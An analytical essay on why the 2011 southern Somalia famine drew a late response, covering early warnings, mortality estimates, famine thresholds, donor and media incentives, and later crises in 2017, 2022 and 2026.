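Southern Somalia has two rainy seasons, from October to December and from April to June. The rains of spring 2010 were exceptionally good, and the number of people short of food fell. La Niña began that summer. This periodic cooling of the tropical Pacific tends to bring drought to East Africa. *2011 famine in South Somalia*, by Nur, Busili and other nutrition analysts at FSNAU, lists the warnings that followed. The details of the response come from Bailey and from *A Dangerous Delay* (Hillier and Dempsey, 2012), a joint report by Oxfam and Save the Children.

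| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | FSNAU warned that the gains from the good harvest could easily reverse; FEWS NET forecast poor rains | |
| November 2010 | FEWS NET advised early support for farmers and herders | UN agencies and their partners appealed for about $530 million for 2011 |
| January 2011 | FSNAU reported crop failure and a severe water shortage | |
| 15 March 2011 | FEWS NET warned of famine in parts of the south if the next rains were bad enough | The appeal stayed the same |
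| 6 May 2011 | FEWS NET reported that the April rains had been poor | |
| 20 June 2011 | FSNAU reported record food prices after two bad seasons | Oxfam and Save the Children made the crisis a top priority around the end of the month |
| 20 July 2011 | The UN declared famine | Donors had given $309 million |
| 20 August 2011 | The UN had added three more areas on 3 August | Donors had given $625 million, and the appeal had passed $1 billion |

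The March alert was the most specific. FEWS NET wrote that even average rains would leave the food situation critical until May or June. In the worst case, it expected "localized famine conditions" in the south and a significant rise in child deaths.

Donors gave more in the month after the famine declaration than in the seven months before it. In the first half of 2011, they gave less to the Somalia appeal than in any of the three previous years. The agencies had not asked for more either. They assessed needs in September 2010, before the October rains failed, so their November appeal largely did not account for the drought. They did not fully revise it until the end of July 2011.

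In FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough*, Christopher Hillbruner of FEWS NET and Grainne Moloney of FSNAU judged the warnings notable for their timeliness, quantity and quality. They concluded that preventable food emergencies would probably continue, no matter how good the warnings were, as long as nobody had an incentive to act early. They were assessing their own organisations' work, so their praise needs checking against what critics said.

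### Estimating the death toll

Somalia had no systematic registration of deaths, so researchers had to estimate the toll. Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia, 2010-2012*, did so for the two warning services. They started from a simple relation:

excess deaths = (actual death rate − expected death rate) × population × time

The researchers divided the population of southern and central Somalia into 42 groups by region and way of life, such as farmers along the rivers or displaced people in Mogadishu, and estimated each group's death rate month by month. They used household surveys of recent deaths where these existed, and otherwise predicted the rate with a statistical model fitted to 205 surveys from 2007 onwards. The model's inputs included armed clashes, epidemics, the presence of food aid and the amount of grain a day's wage would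 buy. They ran the calculation 10,000 times with randomly drawn values to find the margin of error.

The famine caused about 258,000 excess deaths (range 244,000 to 273,000) between October 2010 and April 2012. About half of the dead were children under five. The famine killed 4.6% of the population of the area studied. In Lower Shabelle, it killed 9% of the population and nearly 18% of young children.

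The expected death rate is the weakest part of this estimate, because nobody can observe how many people would have died without the famine. Checchi and Robinson preferred to estimate it by rerunning their model as if food had stayed as affordable as before and no epidemics had broken out. Two other methods, based on surveys from better times, gave about 164,000 and 196,000 deaths. The widely quoted figure is therefore the highest of three, and the methods together give a range of 143,000 to 273,000. Even the bottom of that range is well above the 50,000 to 100,000 deaths that Hillier and Dempsey cited in January 2012.

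The timing of the deaths matters as much for early warning as the total. By the preferred method, excess deaths began in October 2010 and passed 20,000 a month in May 2011, so more than 50,000 people died between the beginning of May and the famine declaration on 20 July. When the study came out, Philippe Lazzarini, the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, said it confirmed "that we could have done more before famine was declared" (UN News, *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children*, 2013).

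### Why the famine criteria trail the harm

The UN based its declaration on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a scale that runs from phase 1, minimal hunger, to phase 5, famine. USAID (2022) gives three criteria for famine in an area, and analysts need evidence of all three: extreme food shortage in one household out of five or more, acute malnutrition in 30% or more of children, and a daily death rate of two or more per 10,000 people.

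A common scale can help settle whether there is a famine. One early-warning specialist told Bailey that nobody disputed this in 2011, although people had in earlier emergencies. But the scale causes problems when donors wait for a famine declaration before they start paying.

The famine threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people a day equals 200 deaths a day in a population of one million, or about 6,000 a month. Checchi and Robinson put the expected rate in southern and central Somalia at 0.5 to 0.8 per 10,000, which is 50 to 80 deaths a day. When a population of that size reaches the threshold, hunger and the diseases that come with it are already killing an extra 120 to 150 people a day.

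Measurement adds a further delay. Survey teams ask households about deaths over the previous three months and report the average. An average of 200 deaths a day over 90 days comes to 18,000 deaths, at least 10,800 of them excess, before anyone can announce that the area has crossed the famine threshold. If the rate rose steadily from 0.7 deaths per 10,000 people a day, it would have to reach 3.3 by the end of the period to average 2. At that point, 330 people would be dying each day.

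In July 2011, FSNAU's surveys found acute malnutrition above the 30% famine threshold in every part of the south except two riverside zones. Bay was well over that threshold and met every famine criterion except the death rate, which was 1.1 per 10,000 people per day among its farmers and herders. In August the rate was 2.17, and on 5 September the two services reported famine there.

Along the river in Lower Shabelle, the July survey found about six deaths per 10,000 people a day, three times the famine threshold. Nobody had detected the rate crossing that threshold, because the year's first surveys normally took place in June or July. Checchi and Robinson suggest moving them to between February and April.

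The exact thresholds are also open to dispute. Seaman asks in *Famine in Eastern Africa* whether a place where 28% of children are malnourished is really not in famine. Any threshold has this problem, but it would matter less if help increased gradually from one phase to the next. The IPC calls for action well before phase 5, including protecting people's livelihoods from phase 2 onward. But Checchi and Robinson found that aid to Somalia increased appreciably only once the indicators had reached famine levels.

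### What officials stood to lose by acting early

Bailey interviewed 30 people from donor governments, aid agencies and warning services, and held a two-day workshop, to find out why decisions came so late. Within the agencies, staff in the affected countries monitored the warnings, but headquarters decided whether to launch an emergency response, and it was often unclear who at headquarters had the authority. A worried employee might forward a bulletin to a manager who received a hundred emails a day, and feel that this was enough. One interviewee complained that there were no paper trails, so nobody could establish afterwards who had decided against acting, or whether anyone had made a decision. At another agency, staff were slow to raise the alarm because they thought an emergency response would push them over budget. They didn't know that the agency had funding arrangements to prevent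 this.

Officials in donor governments risked more blame by paying early than by waiting. An aid worker described what agencies wanted from them: "We are asking these guys to put their jobs on the line." If officials paid for a crisis that never came, they had wasted taxpayers' money, and anyone could trace the decision to them. If they waited and people starved, they shared the blame with every other donor that had waited. If they paid early and the aid worked, they got no credit, because they could not prove that a famine would otherwise have happened.

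A made-up example shows how strong this bias can be. Suppose an official fears blame for waste and blame for a neglected famine equally, but would share the second equally with nine other donors. If *p* is the probability of famine, the official's expected blame is 1 − *p* for acting early and *p*/10 for waiting. Acting early therefore brings less expected blame only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. Now suppose that early aid costs a fifth as much as late relief and makes late relief unnecessary. Even without counting the lives saved, acting early would then save money on average at any probability above 20%. Between 20% and 91%, the official waits although taxpayers would gain from acting.

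The agencies adjusted their requests to what they thought donors would accept. One of Bailey's interviewees argued that agencies would have looked "ridiculous" asking for more money when donors had covered only 35% of the existing appeal. Hillier and Dempsey add that recent appeals for Somalia had been based more on what agencies could deliver there than on what people needed. Donors suspected agencies of exaggerating and discounted their figures. Donors could therefore learn very little about the hunger from an appeal that stayed at the same level for months, and it may well have reassured them.

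Competition for money caused further delay. The agencies argued over whether to hand out cash or food until the famine declaration forced them to decide. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, funds its country offices partly through a margin on the food they deliver, which gives those offices a reason to prefer food.

The most specific obstacle was American counter-terrorism law. The famine areas were controlled by al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group that the United States had designated a terrorist organisation. Aid workers whose supplies ended up with the group risked up to 15 years in prison. Funding for southern and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mostly because the United States cut its contribution.

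The American government had still prepared for the drought. Its aid agency had already delivered 360,000 tonnes of food to the Horn of Africa, according to the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011). But the government offered additional aid for Somalia only in areas outside al-Shabaab's control, and al-Shabaab controlled the first two areas declared in famine. After the declaration, the government began to reassure aid groups that they would not face prosecution for delivering food in good faith. Some people suspected that donors had deliberately withheld aid to weaken al-Shabaab, a suspicion Bailey calls troubling but unproven.

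Most of Bailey's evidence on incentives comes from what insiders said after a failure, when all of them had some reason to blame the system. He also looked mainly at late responses, which makes it hard to tell whether the same incentives were present when donors acted in time. But his study includes one useful comparison, in which donors responded slowly to a food crisis in Ethiopia in 2000, during its war with Eritrea, and much faster to another in 2003, after Ethiopia had become an important partner in the American "war on terror". Aid officials' career incentives had presumably changed little in three years, so political interest can evidently override them. Bailey himself considers politics the most important factor.

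### War and access

A rival explanation is that nobody could have delivered much aid in southern Somalia, however early the money came. In *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (2013), Seal and Bailey argue that war was the main reason a drought became a famine. (Bailey also wrote the Chatham House study.) They list five things agencies need to respond to a warning in time: presence in the area, access to the people in need, enough money, the capacity to operate, and legal protection. Somalia had problems with all five. WFP withdrew from the south in January 2010 after repeated attacks on its staff and a UN finding that armed groups were diverting its food. Al-Shabaab then banned it from returning. The group also taxed farmers and reportedly restricted the movement of people trying to flee. *The Australian response*, an evaluation for Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), also calls the war and the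 sanctions the critical issue, but adds that this doesn't excuse the lack of early action.

Access was difficult, but Médecins Sans Frontières, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Somali Red Crescent and Islamic charities kept working in areas under al-Shabaab before and during the famine. Other agencies expanded quickly once the money arrived, although al-Shabaab still held much of the south. This suggests that lack of money caused some of the shortfall before July. Better access to Mogadishu also helped these agencies expand, so they might not have been able to do as much in March.

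The same drought hit Kenya and Ethiopia, which offer a better test because both had functioning governments and al-Shabaab did not govern the affected areas. The response was still late in both countries. Kenya did not declare an emergency until 30 May 2011, and its government set up coordination between agencies three months later. An evaluation that Hillier and Dempsey cite found a general failure to take preventive action in the two countries from late 2010. Yet deaths did not reach catastrophic levels in either country, except among refugees.

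So incentives like those Bailey describes probably explain why help was late in all three countries. War, lost access and the long withdrawal of aid probably explain why the delay killed so many more people in Somalia.

Somalia's recent past supports the second part. Food was also short in 2008 and 2009, but WFP was still delivering aid for most of that time, and surveys found no jump in deaths. In Checchi and Robinson's model, a lack of aid and a collapse in what wages could buy together raised the death rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. This is a correlation, and the 2011 harvest was far worse, so this evidence can't show how many people earlier aid would have saved.

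### A country always in emergency

Donors may also have stopped noticing the warnings. "The map of Somalia is painted red every year", one aid worker told Bailey. In August 2010, just after a good harvest, the median rate of acute malnutrition in the south was 16%, already above the 15% at which agencies normally declare an emergency. People who see such figures every year have trouble telling an ordinary bad year from an exceptional one.

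But the median did rise, to 25% by January 2011 and 36% by August. A trigger set at 15% was useless in Somalia because the country was nearly always above it. One that responded to a sharp rise over a few months would have gone off in January, six months before the declaration. Habit also doesn't explain why donors gave less than usual in early 2011; the American cuts are a better explanation.

FEWS NET published its famine alert in March 2011, four days after the Japanese tsunami and during the Arab Spring. These events may have made the delay worse by distracting donors, but they are unlikely to be its main cause, since donors had also been slow to respond to droughts in Niger in 2005 and in Kenya in 2005–06 and 2008–09.

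### Were the warnings clear enough?

Some critics think the warning services share the blame. Seaman, who worked for the research group Evidence for Development, argues that to be useful to donors, a warning has to specify who will need food, how much, by what date, and what will happen if they don't get it. In his view, the IPC describes current conditions and gives no logical basis for prediction. FSNAU's report of early March 2011 described appalling conditions but contained no clear projection, he writes, and FEWS NET attempted only a limited one. He contrasts this with Malawi in 2005–06, where analysts modelled household incomes in detail and, he believes, helped to prevent a famine.

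One donor told Bailey that FEWS NET's February warning of a possible severe crisis was "not useful to unlock resources". A warning provider recalled that donors only wanted to know how many people would die. Warning services rarely forecast deaths because it is difficult. Bailey recommends that they try, partly because officials who acted early could then measure their success against the forecast.

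The aid agencies were cautious in public as well. Valerie Guarnieri, WFP's regional director, told VOA that the alarm "wasn't sounded loud enough and clearly enough". Aid Thoughts' *Famine prediction bleg* (2011) asked readers to find any charity that had used the word "famine" about that year before FEWS NET did. Readers found a January press release from Oxfam about the worsening drought, but it did not use the word. One commenter said that many charities had been raising the alarm privately with the American government, but avoided the word in public because critics accused them of using it too loosely.

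Seaman is right that most of the early bulletins were conditional and lacked the numbers a finance official would want. He goes too far in suggesting that the UN first appealed for money in July, since it had an appeal open from November. Events after March also count against the idea that vagueness was the main problem. By May the rains had been poor and FEWS NET's worst case was coming true, which removed most of the uncertainty, but donors waited another two months.

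The March warning came late. Agencies working with herders in the Horn of Africa typically needed three to five months to start a new programme. Even if donors had paid on the day of the alert, such a programme would have begun between mid-June and mid-August, when more than 20,000 people a month were already dying. To prevent the worst, agencies without advance preparations would have had to begin setting up programmes between November and January, when the forecasts were less certain and FEWS NET had not yet warned of famine.

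Bailey proposes matching the size of the response to the confidence of the forecast. The first warning would release a little money for joint planning and for no-regret measures, which are worth taking whether or not the predicted crisis arrives. If the first rains failed, donors would pay to protect livelihoods, for example by buying herders' animals while they are still healthy enough to fetch a good price. A second failure would trigger the full emergency response. Agencies can also shorten their own delays. Those working with herders found that they could cut start-up time to a few weeks or even days by preparing in advance, mostly without extra funding. An agency that had done this could have waited for the March alert and still delivered aid by the end of April.

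## Why voters and news media respond late to slow disasters

Bailey reports that during the 2011 drought in the Horn of Africa, donor governments' staff in the region struggled to get money from their capitals until the news at home covered the crisis. Aid officials answer to ministers, who answer to voters, so some of the delay may come from what voters reward and what they see on the news. Most research on this is about the United States, which has good records of votes and television broadcasts.

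### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether American voters reward presidents for spending on preparedness before disasters or only for spending on relief afterwards. They combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in about 3,100 counties. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief, such as compensation for lost crops, and $195 million a year on preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning.

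Their model, slightly simplified, was:

vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + *b*₁ × relief + *b*₂ × preparedness + controls

The model controls for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each year, such as the state of the economy. It therefore tests whether a county that received more money than usual also voted for the president's party more than usual. For both kinds of spending, the model uses the logarithm of one plus dollars per person.

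For relief, *b*₁ was 0.454. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. For preparedness, *b*₂ was −0.136, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Given the margin of error, voters may reward preparedness slightly, but at most about 15% as much as they reward relief.

Preparedness spending still prevented much more damage than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle and the earlier preparedness spending $670 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage (0.105 × 47 / 0.67), or about $15 when discounted benefits in later cycles are included. The margin of error on the $7.37 runs from roughly $1.60 to $13, so even at the low end the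 spending pays for itself within four years. These figures are averages, and an additional dollar would probably prevent less damage because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for voters' indifference to preparedness spending. Voters gave no credit even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the reason isn't just that a later president gets the credit. They also rewarded relief from early in the term about as much as relief from the year before the election, which suggests that they don't simply forget. The kind of relief mattered more. Voters rewarded payments to individuals but not collective relief such as clearing debris, so their apparent short-sightedness may partly be a preference for direct payments. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, however, so these data can't show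 whether voters would reward a grant to strengthen their own roof.

The study can't fully establish cause because presidents don't hand out relief at random, and counties that had supported the president's party received more of it. Healy and Malhotra controlled for past votes, but the same pattern would appear if the White House sent money where it already expected to gain votes. In *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, Farkas and Kim (2025) find that a county's political alignment with the president also affects flood decisions by officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

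Whether voters are irrational is also debatable. According to *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023), disasters can change how rational people vote by helping them learn how competent the incumbent is. Gasper and Reeves (2011) found that voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage between 1970 and 2006, but reacted far more strongly to what those officials did about it. Voters therefore seem to pay attention mainly once there is a disaster for officials to respond to, and they have much less to judge when a government prevents one.

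### Which disasters reach the news

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, and the American television networks ignored the storm. They had covered an Indian storm of about the same size the year before. The US ambassador declared the earlier storm a disaster, which released American aid, but did not do so for the 1999 storm.

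Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether news coverage itself affects disaster relief. Comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would be misleading, because worse disasters attract both more coverage and more aid. They therefore used two measures that are linked to coverage but unrelated to the victims' needs. One was whether the Olympic Games were taking place, and the other was the time that news programmes gave to their top three stories, which rises when there is a lot of other news.

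Eisensee and Strömberg examined 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. American networks covered about 10% of them, and the American government's disaster office sent relief to 19%. A disaster during the Olympics was 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. It had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as a disaster on an ordinary day. Disasters during the Games were no more or less severe than others. The Games might also have distracted politicians directly, but the result held when they left out the most politically charged Games.

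Coverage had the largest effect on disasters of borderline newsworthiness, raising their chance of relief by about 70 percentage points. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, since most would have received aid, or gone without it, whether or not the networks covered them.

Eisensee and Strömberg also estimated how many deaths each type of disaster needs for the same chance of coverage, other things being equal.

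| Disaster | Share on network news | Deaths needed for equal coverage (volcano = 1) | Share receiving US relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

The figure of 38,920 is far less certain than it looks. The sample contained only 38 food shortages, of which the networks covered about one. The ratio is *e* to the power of 0.64/0.0605, where 0.64 is the gap in newsworthiness between volcanoes and food shortages and 0.0605 is the effect of deaths on coverage. Reducing the gap by 0.2, about two standard errors, reduces the ratio to about 1,400. Eisensee and Strömberg also left out emergencies caused by war and counted only stories broadcast within 40 days of a disaster's recorded start, so a famine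 that reached television after four months counted as ignored. Food shortages almost certainly get less coverage than volcanoes, but the size of the difference is unknown.

The last column shows, however, that droughts received American relief more often than earthquakes did, even though television hardly covered them. A slow disaster can therefore get help with little coverage. But the data show only whether relief came, not how much or how late, and for most of the period an ambassador's declaration by itself released no more than $25,000.

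*Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) finds a similar bias around the world. In 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries, foreign coverage rose after disasters, but mainly after earthquakes, accidents and wildfires. The University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026), a summary of the published version, reports that generally only media in the affected country cover a drought. Floods also get little foreign coverage although many are fast, so speed can't be the whole explanation. Dramatic pictures and personal ties between countries also matter. The researchers estimate that German media would treat a storm that killed 62 people in Mexico much like one that killed 100 in Bangladesh.

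The news media's need for pictures is a particular problem for early warning, because a slow disaster produces few while there is still time to act. One aid worker told Bailey how hard it had been to persuade a reporter to visit Niger before the 2010 food crisis, when there were no "dead cattle and cracked earth" to film.

### Focusing events and policy windows

Michael Glantz, who studied slow environmental change, wrote in 1994 that a creeping problem is "not much worse today than it was yesterday" and will probably be little worse tomorrow. Acute malnutrition in southern Somalia more than doubled in the year to August 2011. The average daily rise was only about a twentieth of a percentage point, so no single day gave editors a headline or ministers a reason to change policy.

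In the 1990s the political scientist Thomas Birkland described the opposite of a slow disaster, which he called a focusing event. It is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of worse harm, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and the authorities learn of it at almost the same time, so officials can't deal with it quietly and campaigners can start pressing for change at once. An earthquake meets all these conditions, but a famine meets few of them, since specialists usually know about it months before the public does. A famine declaration can act as a focusing event, as it did for Somalia, but by then many people have died. Some people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot" that would draw the same attention with less harm.

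Attention alone doesn't change policy. John Kingdon argued in 1984 that a policy window opens when, at the same time, people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the political mood is favourable. These windows close quickly, so advocates need to have a proposal ready beforehand.

In January 2005, experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but the warning had little effect. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The next year, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Support was 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not directly protect. California's levees had changed little since the warning, but voters had now seen levees fail in New Orleans.

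In New Orleans itself, interest in hurricane protection soon faded after Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of residents put levee and pump repairs among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern, though the second question was narrower, so these figures exaggerate the fall. A similar loss of urgency had followed Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government began improving the city's levees after that storm and planned to finish in 1978, but the work was still incomplete when Katrina struck in 2005.

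Healy and Malhotra found that disaster damage in a county did not significantly predict later preparedness spending there, so most disasters apparently create no opportunity for reform. People who remember only the disasters that led to reform can easily overrate the effect of focusing events.

### Sen on democracy, famine and chronic hunger

The economist Amartya Sen was more optimistic about voters and the press, at least on famine. From the early 1980s he argued that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Elections give a government a strong reason to prevent famine, because its opponents can easily use mass starvation against it. A free press also tells the government what is happening. During China's famine of 1958–61, which killed around 30 million people, local officials reported harvests that didn't exist. According to Sen,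 the leadership believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it had. India has had severe droughts since independence but no comparable famine. During the drought of 1973, the state of Maharashtra employed about five million people on public works so that they could afford food.

A famine rarely affects more than a tenth of a country's people, so the victims can't vote a government out unless other voters learn about the famine and are angry about it. Voters are much less likely to react this way to chronic hunger, which kills steadily and gives newspapers little new to report. In 1989 Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that India would have had nearly four million fewer deaths a year if its death rate had been as low as China's. On that estimate, about as many extra people died in India every eight years as in the whole Chinese famine, and Indian governments did not lose elections over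 it.

Eisensee and Strömberg found famines among the least newsworthy natural disasters, and they note that Sen, by contrast, considered famines newsworthy. Both views can be right, because famine is dramatic compared with chronic hunger but not compared with a volcanic eruption, and Sen was mainly concerned with a country's own press.

Critics have found several possible exceptions to Sen's rule. Bangladesh had an elected government during the famine of 1974, as did Sudan in 1988, when famine killed perhaps 250,000 people, mostly southerners caught in the civil war. The political scientist Olivier Rubin has examined the food crises in Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, all under elected governments. Sen's defenders reply that Bangladesh and Sudan were young or partial democracies, and that the death tolls in the other cases are disputed and may be too low for them to count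 as substantial famines. Each reply is reasonable, but together they make the rule hard to disprove. The Sudanese case suggests a narrower rule, that elections protect people whose deaths would lose the government votes, because the government in Khartoum had few votes to lose in the war zone.

Democracies also tend to be richer and more peaceful than other countries, which would protect them from famine anyway. A comparison within one democracy is therefore more convincing. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found in 2002 that Indian state governments responded more strongly to crop failures and floods where more people read newspapers.

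Governments that depend on foreign aid may have a reason to keep quiet about slow disasters. *No relief* (Grossman, 2024) argues that asking donors for help in a drought makes a government look incompetent, because it had time to prepare. Asking for help after a sudden disaster carries less of this stigma.

### News coverage and foreign policy

Sen's argument is about governments and their own citizens. Somalis had no vote in Washington or London, so the help they received depended on whether foreign voters heard about them and on what foreign governments wanted in the region. Bailey concludes, partly from two studies, that strategic interests matter at least as much as news coverage. Drury, Olson and Van Belle (2005) analysed American disaster aid from 1964 to 1995 and found that foreign policy, such as whether the country was an ally, mattered most in deciding whether to help, while media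 coverage mattered only marginally. Olsen, Carstensen and Høyen (2003) compared emergencies of the 1990s and early 2000s. *Humanitarian crises*, the short version of their study, sets out the three explanations they tested: media coverage, donors' political interests and the strength of the aid organisations on the ground. They found that coverage was rarely decisive and that donors' security interests usually mattered more.

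Such interests can change a response quickly, as they did in Afghanistan. According to Bailey, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the estimated number of people affected by the country's food crisis rose from 3.5 million in September to 9 million in November, and food aid increased significantly.

But "marginal" describes only the decision whether to help. Scott, Bunce and Wright (2021), in *The Influence of News Coverage on Humanitarian Aid*, point out that Drury and his colleagues also found a large association between coverage and the amount of aid. Each extra *New York Times* story was associated with about half a million dollars more in aid, a larger increase than that associated with 1,500 deaths. These are correlations, and newspapers may write more about places their government already cares about. The Olympics method deals with that problem, but it doesn't measure how much foreign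 policy matters, because Eisensee and Strömberg's model controls for each country's lasting ties with the United States.

These findings are fairly compatible. Donors probably decide many cases in advance based on strategic interests, and news coverage can sway them in undecided cases and increase the amount they give. But researchers disagree about which interests matter. In *Determinants of International Emergency Aid*, Fink and Redaelli found that donors favoured oil exporters and countries close to home, but also countries less politically aligned with them, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for allies.

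Scott and colleagues interviewed 30 senior aid officials in 16 donor countries about how news affects their decisions. Most believed that a sudden burst of national coverage could increase emergency aid, usually because ministers, members of parliament or the public then pressured them. One of Bailey's interviewees described such a case, in which a minister's office wanted "something to spend 10 million on by the afternoon".

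The officials said that news did not affect their annual budgets, which usually make up 70% to 90% of a donor's humanitarian aid. Some gave more to crises that the media had neglected, because they assumed other donors were following the headlines. They had an obvious reason to present themselves as principled, and they tended to suspect other governments of being less so. If their account is right, a long-running crisis already in the annual budget can be funded reasonably well without news coverage. Funding for a drought that worsens halfway through the year is less secure, because the extra money has to come from the emergency reserve, where sudden news has the most influence.

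## Somalia in 2017, 2022 and 2026: later warnings compared

Since 2011, Somalia has come close to famine in 2017, 2022 and 2026. The monitoring services and most of the dangers were the same each time, but donors gave very different amounts. Comparing the three years can help show whether the response depends more on the quality of the warning or on donors' budgets and politics that year.

| Crisis | Famine warning | Money | Famine declared? | Estimated excess deaths |
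|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 15 March 2011 | $309 million by the declaration on 20 July | Yes | 258,000 |
| 2017 | 17 January 2017 | UN appeal for $864 million that day; $32 million from pooled funds by 3 February | No | 44,700 (2017–2018) or 79,600 (2017–2019) |
| 2022 | By April 2022 | $2.38 billion over the year | No | 43,000 (2022) or 71,100 (January 2022 to June 2024) |
| 2026 | 14 May 2026 | $160 million by mid-May | No, as of 25 November | No estimate yet |

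The sums cover different periods, so they give only a rough idea of how quickly donors paid.

### Two famines that did not happen

The 2017 warning followed poor rains in spring 2016 and a failed rainy season that autumn. FSNAU's *SOMALIA Food Security Alert* (2017) had the words "Famine is possible in 2017" in its headline. FEWS NET (2017) expected famine if the spring rains were very poor, purchasing power fell to the levels of 2010–11 and aid could not reach people. This alert came two months earlier in the year than the 2011 alert.

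The UN asked for $864 million on the same day. Diplomats thought donors were unlikely to pay it, according to Hiiraan Online's *UN warns millions of Somalis are at risk of famine* (2017). On 3 February, the *Humanitarian Bulletin Somalia, January 2017* (2017) from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, reported that $32 million from pooled funds, less than 4% of the appeal, was supporting the drought response. But *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the response to this drought as more proactive than in earlier crises.

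The next drought was longer, with five failed rainy seasons in a row. By April 2022 analysts were warning of a risk of famine. In September they projected famine before the end of the year in Baidoa and Burhakaba, two districts in the southern region of Bay. Donors gave $2.38 billion in 2022, according to Reuters' *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* (2026). This annual total doesn't show how much of the money arrived early enough to prevent deaths. Some experts had expected a famine declaration, but none was made, as The EastAfrican's *Somalia drought killed 43,000 people last year, study shows* (2023) noted.

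### Deaths below the famine threshold

Both crises still killed tens of thousands of people. The usual figure for 2022 is 43,000, from a study by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and Imperial College London. These are deaths above the number expected at 2015–2016 rates, according to FSNAU's *Examining Mortality in Somalia* (2023). Yet the national death rate rose only from 0.33 to 0.38 per 10,000 people a day during 2022, according to UNICEF's *New study finds that 43,000 “excess deaths” may have occurred in 2022*, well below the famine threshold of 2.

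A small rise in the death rate can kill 43,000 people in a year if it affects a whole country. In a population of 17 million, that is about 118 deaths a day, or 0.07 per 10,000 people. A famine confined to one district of 200,000 people, about the size of Burhakaba, would kill 40 people a day if its death rate were exactly at the threshold. Of these, 24 to 30 would be excess deaths by the baseline that Checchi and Robinson used for 2011. The crisis of 2022, in which no famine was declared, therefore killed four or five times as many people a day as a declared famine of this size would.

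The estimate of 43,000 excess deaths in 2022 is still reasonable, but it is very uncertain. Ouchtar and colleagues repeated the estimate using 496 household surveys and a model that predicts deaths using data on drought, admissions for malnutrition, measles and malaria. With 2015–2016 as the drought-free baseline, they estimated 71,100 excess deaths from January 2022 to June 2024, with a range of 28,200 to 125,100. With 2020–2021 as the baseline, the estimate rose to 104,700. If 43,000 is right, about 60% of the 71,100 deaths came in the first twelve of those thirty months. That is plausible, but the margins of error are too wide to confirm it, and the true number for 2022 could easily be 50% higher or lower.

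The estimates also differ on the share of deaths among children under five, which was half in the older study and 70% or 91% in the new one, depending on the comparison period. Ouchtar and colleagues modelled child deaths separately from all deaths, so their two estimates are not necessarily consistent. Their surveys also missed densely populated areas in the south and centre, probably because teams couldn't reach them.

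*Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018* (Warsame, Frison and Checchi, 2023) estimated 44,700 excess deaths during the earlier drought, in 2017–2018, and up to 163,800 in a pessimistic scenario. Ouchtar and colleagues estimated 79,600, but they covered a longer period and used about five times as many surveys. In 2023 UNICEF said the new drought was already more severe than the one in 2017–2018. The newer estimates suggest that the two droughts were about equally deadly, and that both killed far fewer people than the famine of 2010–2012.

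### Somalia in 2026

The 2026 crisis began with an autumn rainy season that FEWS NET (2025) described as one of the driest on record. Much of the country received less than 30% of its average rain. WFP was already running out of money and had planned to cut the number of people receiving emergency food aid from 1.1 million in August 2025 to 350,000 in November, according to allAfrica's *Millions in Somalia At Risk of Worsening Hunger*. allAfrica's *Number of People Going Hungry Nearly Doubles in a Year* (2026) reported that 6.5 million people were in IPC phase 3 or worse by February, nearly twice as many as a year earlier.

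The UN still reduced its appeal, from $1.4 billion for 2025, of which it had received only $397 million, to $852 million for 2026 (Africanews, 2026). OCHA's *Somalia 2026 Humanitarian Needs and Response Plan* counted 20% fewer people in need than the year before and attributed the drop to stricter definitions. A donor who looked only at the totals would have thought conditions were improving. The unchanged appeal of early 2011 had been misleading in much the same way.

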